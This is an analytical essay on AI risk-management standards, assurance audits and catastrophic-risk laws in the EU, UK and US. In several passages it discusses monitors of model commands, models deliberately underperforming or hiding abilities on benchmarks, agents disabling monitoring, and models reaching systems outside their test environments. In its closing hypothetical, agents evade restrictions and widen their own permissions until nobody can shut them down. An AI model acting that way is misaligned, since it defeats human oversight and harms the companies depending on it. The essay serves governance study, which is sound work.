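If the risk is too high, the provider has to reduce it. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, gives the order of preference as safe design, then protective measures, then information and training for users. ISO/IEC Guide 51 justifies this order on the grounds that safety built into a design tends to last, whereas guards can fail and users may not read instructions. The waterworks supplier could fit a pump that is too small to deliver a dangerous dose, add an automatic shut-off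 valve, or print a warning. With a language model, the equivalents might be withholding access to the pump controls, having a monitor check every command, or publishing a usage policy.

The provider then assesses the residual risk, or the risk that remains after these measures, for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The second assessment is needed because individually acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. Twenty hazards, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of hurting someone in a year, together give a chance of about 1 in 1,000. If the overall residual risk is unacceptable, the provider is not allowed to put the system on the market, according to VDE. If it is acceptable, the provider describes it in the instructions for use and continues to monitor the system after release.

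### Who decides what is acceptable

The provider sets the limit, because the draft calls for objective criteria but does not specify an acceptable level of risk. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk management standard for products such as pacemakers and infusion pumps, uses almost the same wording.

The JTC 21 draft somewhat restricts how the provider sets acceptable risk, which has to reflect "the current values of society", not only the provider's own. A note recommends consulting the people a system could affect when setting the criteria, and an annex covers the objective evidence for those criteria. Another annex covers criteria for interferences with rights, but fundamental rights are still a problem because the draft recognises some as absolute, meaning that no circumstances justify interfering with them. A provider can't promise a zero probability of interference, and it is unclear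 what other level would be acceptable.

The definition of risk also leaves open how to compare rare catastrophes with frequent, smaller harms. Suppose one hazard kills one person a year on average, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people. If the provider multiplies probability by severity, both come to one expected death a year. But the definition requires only a "combination" of the two, so the provider could instead give extra weight to mass casualties, or place both hazards on a chart with rows for probability and columns for severity. If the bottom row of the chart is "less than once in 10,000 years" and the provider accepts everything in that row, it would accept the catastrophic hazard but could reject the other one. Another provider could use the same definition and reach the opposite decision.

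Drafting rules may encourage committees to leave such choices open. CENELEC's *Drafting EN IEC standards for citation in the OJEU*, which covers European versions of IEC standards, allows only verifiable requirements and bans phrases such as "sufficiently strong". A committee that cannot agree on a number can satisfy a rule like this by requiring a documented procedure. An auditor can check whether a provider has written down its criteria much more easily than whether those criteria are good. Verifiability rules may therefore lead committees to require paperwork as well as measurements.

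### Showing that a rare harm is rare enough

Once the provider has set a limit, it has to show that the system meets that limit. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. A test plan that allows for one failure needs about 4.7 million.

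Even a failure rate of one in a million can be too lenient. If the waterworks system sets the dose every minute, it makes 525,600 decisions a year, so that rate would mean a dangerous dose about every two years. To show that such doses occur less than once in 1,000 years, the supplier would need 3,000 years without a dangerous dose, or about 1.6 billion decisions. A simulator that ran 1,000 decisions a second would finish in 18 days, but it would include only the kinds of flood and sensor fault its programmers had thought of.

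If one realistic run of an AI agent costs a dollar, three million runs cost $3 million. A leading AI laboratory can afford that, but most suppliers of recruitment software can't.

These figures give providers a reason to choose limits that they can feasibly show they meet. A threshold of one failure in 10,000 takes only 30,000 trials, so a provider that has to meet its own probabilistic threshold may prefer it to one in a million, however severe the harm. The need to measure could plausibly draw attention away from catastrophes in this way, although no provider has yet had to apply the standard. The cause would be the Act's requirement for thresholds and the provider's freedom to set them, not the definition of risk.

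### Analysis where trials are not enough

Safety engineers have never relied on trials alone. Fowler describes the four "safety integrity levels" of IEC 61508. At the highest level, a protective function that works continuously is allowed fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Showing this by trials alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, which is about 34,000 years, or 34 years with 1,000 copies running side by side.

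Engineers divide the problem up instead. In a fault tree, they start from the harmful event and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose the dosing system orders a dangerous dose in at most one hour in 1,000, and the shut-off valve fails to stop it at most once in 1,000 demands. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous dose gets through in at most one hour in a million. Engineers can support each figure with about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 6,000 in total instead of three million.

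The saving depends on the model and the valve failing independently. A company might replace the valve with a second AI model that checks the first one's commands. If the two models learned from similar data, the same unusual sensor reading could cause both to fail. If that happened in one of every 20,000 hours, dangerous doses would get through at 50 times the calculated rate, however well each model had done in its own trials.

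Fowler also thinks some rail and air traffic standards focus too much on whether protective systems are reliable and too little on how much risk they remove. For example, a valve that never fails doesn't help if the AI adds too little chlorine and bacteria survive. Reliability is easier to quantify than risk reduction, so Fowler's complaint resembles the suspicion about AI standards, but the rail and air traffic industries had the problem without AI.

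Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a survey of research and regulation, explain that risk is harder to analyse in AI models because methods designed for systems whose workings engineers can inspect do not apply to them directly. They do not expect formal proofs of safety for complex AI systems at this stage. Further training also changes a model's internal values, so any proof about the earlier version no longer applies. They favour assurance based on data, using simulation to generate dangerous situations safely. Testing then gradually returns to real roads, because simulators are never entirely accurate.

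The engineers' answer is therefore convincing for the waterworks, where a small pump limits the dose whatever the model does. It is much less convincing for an agent that writes and runs its own code, because nobody can list all the ways it might cause harm, and a fault tree leaves out any that aren't listed. Bisconti and Galisai accept that hazard probabilities are hard to estimate for new models. When nobody knows the right threshold, they suggest releasing a system in stages, with restrictions and monitoring for early signs of trouble. This should work well for failures that start small, but not if the first failure is already a disaster.

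### A separate route for the most capable models

The draft's defenders can also say that it was never meant to cover catastrophes caused by the most capable models. The Commission's slides show that a separate branch of the Act covers general-purpose models and includes risk management for those that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable ones. On this view, leaving engineered pandemics out of prEN 18228 is no more a fault than leaving road design out of a standard for car brakes.

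This is a fair defence of the committee, but building a high-risk system on a general-purpose model involves both branches. The waterworks supplier may know how its pumps fail but have little access to the model's internals. The model's developer may have tested it for dangerous abilities without knowing that it would control chlorine. Bisconti and Galisai warn of a similar gap between sector regulators and digital regulators, where each assumes that the other is checking. Suppliers and developers could easily make the same assumption about each other.

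## Assurance: what auditors and certificates vouch for

When a supplier and a model developer each assume that the other has done the checking, a buyer needs proof that somebody did it. Companies and governments call this "assurance", meaning evidence and argument that give others justified confidence in a claim. The claim may be about a model, one feature of a product or the organisation behind it, so two companies that both advertise "independent assurance" may have paid for quite different work.

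| Use of "assurance" | What people examine | Who examines it | Criterion | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance case (ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026) | An argument that a system has a stated property | The developer, and a reviewer if it invites one | Whether the evidence supports the claim | Any behaviour the claim doesn't cover |
| Management system certificate (ISO/IEC 42001) | How an organisation runs its AI work | A certification body | The standard's requirements and the organisation's own policies | Whether the model is dangerous |
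| AI assurance services (UK government usage) | Whatever the client wants to know about | The developer, a company using the system, or a hired firm | Whatever the client and the firm agree | Anything the client didn't ask about |

A hypothetical developer, Tarnside, could obtain all three. It trains a large language model and sells it as an agent that writes and runs code.

### An argument for one claim

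An assurance case consists of a claim, the evidence for it and the reasoning that connects them. The best-known kind is the safety case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines safety cases as structured arguments, supported by evidence, that justify the safety of a system.

Suppose Tarnside claims that its agent won't give an amateur significant help in making a dangerous pathogen. If Tarnside relies on safeguards, it has to show that its filters stop disguised requests, that customers can't switch the filters off, and that thieves can't copy the model and run it without the filters. A red team could test the filters with disguised requests, an engineer could inspect the customer controls, and a security firm could try to steal the model. Tarnside also has to state its assumptions, such as that the red team was as skilled as a real attacker.

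Writing the argument out makes gaps easier to find. A reviewer might notice that Tarnside lets customers train the model further on their own data, which can weaken its refusals, and that nobody tested this. Writing it out also shows how doubts add up, which a list of separate passes would hide. If the main claim depends on ten independent sub-claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

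ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 specifies what an assurance case must contain and how the parts fit together, but it sets no requirements for the quality of the contents. A complete but unconvincing case can therefore conform. Tarnside could also pick an easier claim, such as that its agent completes routine programming tasks reliably, and fully support it without asking the model about biology. An assurance case leads to a test for a catastrophic danger only if a law, a customer or the developer's own policy calls for a claim about that danger.

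### A certificate without a dangerous-capability test

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for the organisation. A company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their impact on people and society, act on what it finds, keep records and audit itself. An annex lists controls, one of which is to define and document how the company will verify and validate its systems. The company states which controls apply to it and justifies leaving out the rest. Certification bodies, not ISO, issue certificates after their auditors have read the documents, interviewed staff and sampled the records.

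Tarnside defines the scope of its management system as developing and selling the coding agent. Its product managers assess the risks and list insecure code, leaks of customers' files and outages. They choose a test for each, set pass marks, run the tests, file the results and name a manager responsible for them. The auditors pick 20 records and find a completed test and a signature for each. Tarnside gets its certificate, although nobody has checked whether the model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network.

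An experienced auditor might well ask why the risk assessment for a coding agent doesn't mention cyberattacks, and could record a weakness if Tarnside had no answer. The auditor is less likely to ask about pathogens. But the standard doesn't list dangerous capabilities and lets companies set their own risk criteria, so Tarnside could reply that it had considered both dangers and judged them negligible in a tool for programmers. A more careful company could spend months testing for both and hold the same certificate. A buyer can therefore learn almost nothing from the certificate about whether such tests took place or what the results were.

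ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require a pathogen test because it has to suit a hospital that buys scheduling software as well as a company that trains frontier models, and the test would make no sense for the hospital. A preference for what is measurable doesn't explain the omission, since most of what the standard requires, such as policies, roles and reviews, produces no score.

### The British market for assurance

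The UK government uses "assurance" most broadly. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes AI assurance as ways to measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems. Developers, companies that use AI, and outside firms can all do this. If Tarnside hired a consultancy to look for bias, paid a security firm to attack its servers and had its own engineers run benchmarks, all of that would be assurance. A test for dangerous capabilities would also count, if Tarnside ordered one.

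Some services use fixed criteria. The IEEE Standards Association, an engineers' organisation, bases its certification programme, *IEEE CertifAIEd*, on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An assessor using those four criteria would learn useful things about a recruitment tool, but would have little reason to check whether a model could help somebody build a weapon.

DSIT counted more than 524 companies in the British assurance market and estimated that they contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It forecast that this contribution would exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to AI adoption. Less than a year earlier, the government report *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) had said the market could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035. The forecasts are so far apart that neither deserves much weight. Independent third-party firms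 make up a relatively small part of the market.

The roadmap, published on 3 September 2025, names four obstacles to third-party assurance. The first is ensuring quality, because AI is still changing and it is unclear what standards assurance providers should meet. The existing certifications for AI assurance had no accreditation from UKAS, the national accreditation body, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Second, providers struggle to find people who understand machine learning as well as law, ethics and technical standards. Third, they often can't get the information they need from developers. Fourth, their methods have to keep pace with new AI capabilities, which ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, also lists among the main challenges.

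*Auditing AI Without Illusions*, by the blogger wildandempty, summarises three ways DSIT considered to raise the quality of assurance: professional credentials for individuals, certification of assurance methods, and accreditation of firms. Credentials would help a buyer avoid an unqualified assessor, but a qualified assessor can still use a poor test. Certifying methods addresses that problem if somebody knows what a good test looks like. Methods for testing dangerous capabilities change quickly, so a certified method could soon be out of date. Accreditation shows that a firm is competent to do a defined kind of work, so somebody has to define that work too.

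The UK government chose to begin with people and institutions. According to its summary, it committed to convening a consortium that would work towards an AI assurance profession, developing a skills framework, and setting up an AI Assurance Innovation Fund focused on the eight sectors in its industrial strategy. The consortium would also work out what information assurance firms need. Wiggin (2025), a media and technology law firm, reports that the options included technical ways to give auditors access to AI systems and government-backed guidelines on sharing information. Such access would matter for catastrophic risk, because an outside firm can examine how a model behaves without its safeguards only if the developer provides a version with them removed.

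The Starmer government, which published the roadmap, left office in 2026, and the government's website now labels the roadmap as that administration's publication. The label doesn't mean the roadmap has been withdrawn, and it doesn't show whether the new government will keep to the plans. The roadmap doesn't require developers to hire an assurance firm. Even if every commitment in it succeeds, Tarnside could keep choosing which questions it pays to have answered.

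### The White House accord

In the United States, the demand for outside auditors has come faster than the profession that would supply them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", or AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. This includes cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and whether models hack into systems in unintended ways.
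- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

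The accord deals with risks much closer to catastrophic than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. If Tarnside signed, it could no longer leave biology out of its controls just because it sells a programming tool. The companies accepted this without needing a standards body to define a repeatable test first, which counts against the idea that whatever lacks such a test gets overlooked. The accord's emphasis on hacking followed a series of incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models had reached systems outside their test environments.

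On 3 December, administration officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and agreed on dates. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold the board committee's meeting by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

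The auditor's job also changed slightly between the two documents. In September, the auditor was to assess whether controls work. Under the White House's December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies would form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Assessing controls could mean reviewing Tarnside's records once a year and testing its filters. Monitoring model safety sounds like continuous work on the models, which needs much deeper access. The December wording may just be imprecise, since it covers the internal team and the auditor in one phrase, but a company wanting a cheap audit would have reason to prefer the September version.

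The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because companies must hire an auditor a month before they need minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. An early start would let auditors point out weaknesses in the draft standards. But an auditor who helped Tarnside write its standards would later be judging its own advice, which is why Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing and consulting.

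### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

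The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier model safety. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must get all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published.

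Lawyers describe the scope of the audit differently. Levi and colleagues write that it covers compliance with the Act's obligations and the developer's internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) and Wilson Sonsini refer only to the requirements on developers' own frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. On the narrower reading, an auditor might not have to check whether Tarnside reported a serious incident within the required 72 hours. On either reading, the audit covers the framework, which must include the thresholds Tarnside uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it.

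The maximum penalty for failing to have the audit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a moderately thorough audit of a frontier company would cost $1 million or more. The first fine might do little to deter a company that cared only about the next year's costs, although the company would also have to explain to customers why it had no audit.

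### Where the criteria would come from

Under the Illinois Act, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American financial auditing, a similar phrase refers to rules for auditors' work, such as planning an audit and gathering evidence. A separate body of rules, generally accepted accounting principles, governs how a company presents its accounts. A financial auditor needs both, because she checks a sample of invoices as the auditing standards require and uses the accounting principles to judge whether the company recorded the sales in the right year.

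AI safety has no established counterpart to the accounting principles. Brundage and colleagues write that no set of auditing criteria for frontier AI is universally accepted or detailed enough. They add that existing regulation contains few substantive standards, since it generally requires companies to have safety and security policies but specifies little about what those policies must achieve. In a column for accountants, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) writes that the profession the law calls for does not exist.

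The available standards each cover part of what an auditor needs. ISO/IEC 42001 provides criteria for a management system, and ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 provides criteria for the structure of an assurance argument. AEF-1, a newer document from a group of AI evaluation organisations, covers evaluators' independence, access and disclosures. None of these defines how much help with a pathogen is too much. The European draft on risk management lets the provider set the acceptable level of risk, and NIST's TEVV standard is still an outline.

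The federal government is developing classified benchmarks for the cyber abilities of AI models under a June 2026 executive order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. Private auditors could hardly use a classified threshold in a published report, even if the threshold was good.

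So the auditors in Illinois will probably compare each company mainly with its own framework. This can still be demanding. If Tarnside promised in its framework to run a pathogen test before every release and then skipped one, the auditor would have to explain the deviation and the public would read about it. But a developer that promises ten tests and runs nine has a deviation to explain, whereas one that promises three and runs all three has none. Unless customers or regulators compare the frameworks with each other, audits of this kind could encourage companies to promise less.

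### Audits with different levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a more demanding audit. An independent auditor would use deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a frontier developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour (including loss of control), information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

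Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might find Tarnside's coding agent well controlled and never see a more capable model that the company's researchers use internally. Tarnside might loosen a filter a week after the audit. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window might carry out the same requests in small steps once it has software tools. Even excellent safeguards on the public product won't stop a thief from misusing a model copied from a poorly protected server. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily, and often unintentionally, examine what is most legible instead of what matters most for risk. This is similar to the suspicion about standards, but the cause here is limited access and visibility, not a definition.

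They also use "assurance" as financial auditors do, for the degree of confidence an auditor has in a conclusion. An auditor could in principle have high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) show how far a reader can rely on the findings:

| Level | Work involved | What it could still miss | Rough cost | Feasible when, as estimated in January 2026 |
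|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months on one system, mostly through its ordinary interface | Undisclosed systems, hidden abilities, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and partial access to the model's workings | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
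| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, including of the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues assumed that large investments would begin soon when they gave dates for the two highest levels. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. METR, an evaluation organisation, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, and they count that review among the first AAL-1 audits.

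An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that Tarnside's agent can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of Tarnside's own tests, look for signs that it had reported only favorable results, and check that the model it examined is the one customers use. A buyer would learn more about dangerous capabilities from either audit than from the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The accord doesn't specify a level, so its signatories could meet the December deadline with very different audits in mind.

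The proposal calls for predefined criteria so that people can compare companies, but also for auditors who are free to choose their own metrics and change the scope as they go. Rigid criteria encourage box-ticking, while loose ones let companies shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues would manage this with a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditing after the Enron scandal. This body could discipline lenient auditors but would still have to decide what counts as lenient.

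Auditors' dependence on client fees is another difficulty. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A firm that audited all six signatories of the accord for equal fees, and did nothing else, would get about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit, and they want research into ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company under audit. Their contributors include staff of UL Solutions, a product certification company that could gain business from more auditing. This is a reason to examine the cost estimates closely, but not to dismiss the argument.

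### The case for process standards

Certification to a process standard like ISO/IEC 42001 can have some value for catastrophic risk, because tests of a model go out of date quickly. If Tarnside releases a new version every six weeks, a report on the March model is weak evidence about the one customers use in May. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit findings to become misleading within days or weeks. A rule that Tarnside must complete its pathogen tests before each release applies to every version, including ones nobody has designed yet. Company governance changes more slowly than a model does, so an auditor can examine it once or twice a year and still have a fairly current picture.

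Process standards also settle who is responsible, for example by naming a person with the authority to delay a launch if a test goes badly just beforehand. Without such a rule, the safety team may come under pressure to narrow the tests or sign off early, and afterwards everyone can say the decision was someone else's. Outside evaluators have paid less attention to this side of safety. According to Brundage and colleagues, third-party assessments of frontier AI as of December 2025 rarely covered risk governance or safety culture, and concentrated on models' capabilities and, increasingly, their tendencies, such as deceptiveness.

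Evaluators have tested for dangerous capabilities even though the published international standard covers management and doesn't require such tests. This is the opposite of what one would expect if standards determined what gets tested.

The defence works only if the process contains the right test. Tarnside's certified system would have checked every release for insecure code and missed the pathogens each time. A standard for frontier developers could fix this by stating that the company "shall" test each new model for specified dangerous capabilities and that a named executive "shall" decide in writing whether to release it. The committee could write these requirements without agreeing on a universal pass mark, and an auditor could check whether the company had followed them.

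## Systemic and catastrophic risk: the EU Code of Practice and US state laws

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes close to being a standard for which dangers frontier developers should test for. Independent experts wrote its safety and security chapter for the European Commission, which published the final version on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign it commit to assessing four named risks, any of which could be catastrophic. California and New York have since adopted laws that define catastrophic risk with numerical thresholds. If definitions affect what gets tested, these documents should lead developers to test for catastrophic risks.

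### Systemic risk in the AI Act and the Code

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

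The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The chairs of the drafting group assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the duties for such models. In a statement included with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to keep the duties focused on frontier models.

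A signatory must assess the four "specified" risks for every model the chapter covers. It must also list other possible risks, such as major accidents, loss of privacy or concentration of power, and decide which of them, if any, are systemic for its model.

The state of the tests differs a lot among the four. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), reviewed the tests then available, based on the Code's third draft.

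| Specified risk | What the Code covers | Tests in 2025, according to Vanschoren |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making attacks or accidents much easier to cause, or much worse | Several efforts, some on models without safeguards |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Early stage |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large, sophisticated attacks, including on infrastructure | Fairly mature |
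| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | Early stage |

### From a named risk to an evaluation

For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, gathers background information, evaluates the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate".

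Tarnside, the invented developer of coding agents, might start with a scenario in which an amateur uses its model to make a pathogen. It could test the model's knowledge with a set of questions, then run an "uplift" study, in which one group of novices plans laboratory work with the model and another without it. It could test for cyber offence by having the agent try to break into a replica of a company network. It could test for loss of control by giving the agent a long task in a simulated office and checking whether it disables the monitoring. It could test for manipulation by measuring whether volunteers change their minds after long conversations with the model. The Code lists kinds of method but leaves the choice of tests to the provider, as long as the methods suit the risk and include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

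The Code is stricter about the quality of evaluations. They need internal validity, meaning the results are accurate in the test setting. Large samples help, and so does keeping the test questions out of the training data. Evaluations also need external validity, meaning the results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test, and reproducibility, meaning other people can get consistent results with the same materials.

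Testers must be at least as skilled as the attackers in the scenario at bringing out everything the model can do, and must reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. They need adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Qualified outside evaluators must also run tests, unless the provider searched for them early and found none, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with one already assessed.

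That last exception depends partly on light-weight benchmarks, on which the new model must score no higher than the model it is compared with, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. The provider must also foresee no materially different scenario and know of no change that would materially raise the risk. These conditions are sensible, but a model that hid its abilities on the benchmarks might escape the more intensive evaluation designed to catch it.

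In the European draft on risk management, "state of the art" means generally accepted good practice. In the Code, it means the forefront of research and goes beyond best practice, so a signatory can't skip a better test just because it is new. The two definitions therefore lead to different tests, but the drafters' purposes probably explain the difference, because the Code was written for a handful of frontier companies and JTC 21 is writing for thousands of ordinary suppliers.

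### Measurable tiers for catastrophic risks

To decide whether each of the four specified risks is acceptable, a signatory must define measurable tiers of danger for it, including at least one that the model has not reached. For any other systemic risk, the signatory may use different criteria if tiers don't suit it. The Code's measurement requirements are therefore strictest for the risks closest to catastrophe, whereas the hypothesis predicts that requiring measurement will exclude such risks.

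But the demand still influences which aspect of a risk gets measured. Providers must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may also include its propensities, or what it tends to do. Defining tiers by ability works for weapons, because a human attacker supplies the intent and the model supplies only the ability. Loss of control also depends on the model's own tendencies. Tarnside could set a tier at "disables the monitoring software in half of trials when instructed to" and put much less effort into testing whether the model would ever do so uninstructed. Ability is easier to measure than tendency, so testing can still be biased toward ability even under a document that lists loss of control as a risk.

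The Code also requires open-ended testing and reproducible evaluations, although open-ended attacks are hard to repeat. A provider can meet both requirements by recording what the experts did and turning each successful attack into a repeatable test. A provider short of time might run mostly the repeatable tests.

Each provider also decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers have to set their criteria beforehand, so they can't simply relax them when a launch is due. They can revise their frameworks later, but have to record how and why. CSET also criticises how little the public will see, since providers need to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

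### Casualty limits in California and New York

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from a database of AI laws, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm has to leave more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or cost over $1 billion in lost or damaged property. It must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

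- It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Under California's SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it involves both the large harm and the conduct the law describes. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the two as alternatives, which would make any escape from a developer's control a catastrophic risk. Under the statute, an escape counts only if it could plausibly hurt 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property.

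The definition also excludes risks that come from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind, from lawful federal government activity, or from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The exclusion for public information gives developers a reason to compare a model's dangerous answers with what a search engine returns. It is unclear how the exclusion applies to a model that collects 200 public facts and puts them in the right order.

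New York took longer to reach the same definition. The bill its legislature first considered in 2025 used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm did not have to come from a single incident. If a human attacker caused it, the developer's activities had to have made the attack "substantially easier or more likely".

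Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version of the bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's limits, conduct and exclusions. It adds that a fall in share value is not a loss of property, so a scandal that cut a company's market value by $5 billion would not count.

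Both state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's presumption but outside both state laws.

The casualty limits can't be tested directly, because no laboratory test produces a casualty figure. A tester can measure whether a model helps novices complete a laboratory procedure, but somebody then has to work out whether that help could lead to 51 deaths. Both states leave that step to large developers, which must describe how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

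New York's original bill required developers to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to replicate their tests, but the amended law requires published summaries of risk assessments and their results. This change probably matters more for testing than the lower casualty limit. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* also reports that the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

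### "Expert-level assistance" and lower barriers

The state laws and the Code describe help with weapons differently. The California and New York laws use the phrase "expert-level assistance". The Code covers both significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors and significantly increasing the damage they could do.

The American wording suggests comparing the model with an expert, for example by giving it and a group of virologists the same problems, while the European wording suggests comparing novices who have access to the model with novices who don't. The two tests can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a model scores well below the virologists but raises the share of novices who complete a difficult laboratory step from 5% to 20%. That would be a serious finding under the Code, but a developer could argue that the help was not "expert-level" under SB 53.

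This is stronger evidence that wording affects testing than most of the standards provide, because both texts were written with mass-casualty weapons in mind. The effect may be small in practice, since a company that sells the same model in the EU and California has little reason to run separate testing programmes and will probably run both kinds of test if it signs the Code. The wording matters most for a developer that operates only in the United States and wants to do the minimum.

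### A loss of control with no single incident

Suppose Tarnside's agents handle purchasing, billing and access rights at 2,000 companies. Whenever a manager restricts an agent, the agent gets around the restriction and slightly widens its own permissions. After two years, nobody can shut the agents down without stopping the companies' business. Unauthorised purchases have cost each company $1 million, or $2 billion in total, but no single event cost more than a few thousand dollars and nobody has been hurt.

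| Text | Is this scenario covered? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Yes, if the impact on the EU market is significant | No incident or casualty condition |
| Code of Practice | Yes | People can no longer reliably control or shut down the model |
| SB 53, earlier draft | Probably | Harm could come from a "course of conduct" |
| SB 53, as enacted | Probably not | Harm must come from a "single incident" |
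| RAISE, as introduced | If a human who did the same would be committing a suitable crime | No single-incident condition |
| RAISE, as amended | Probably not | Same definition as SB 53 |

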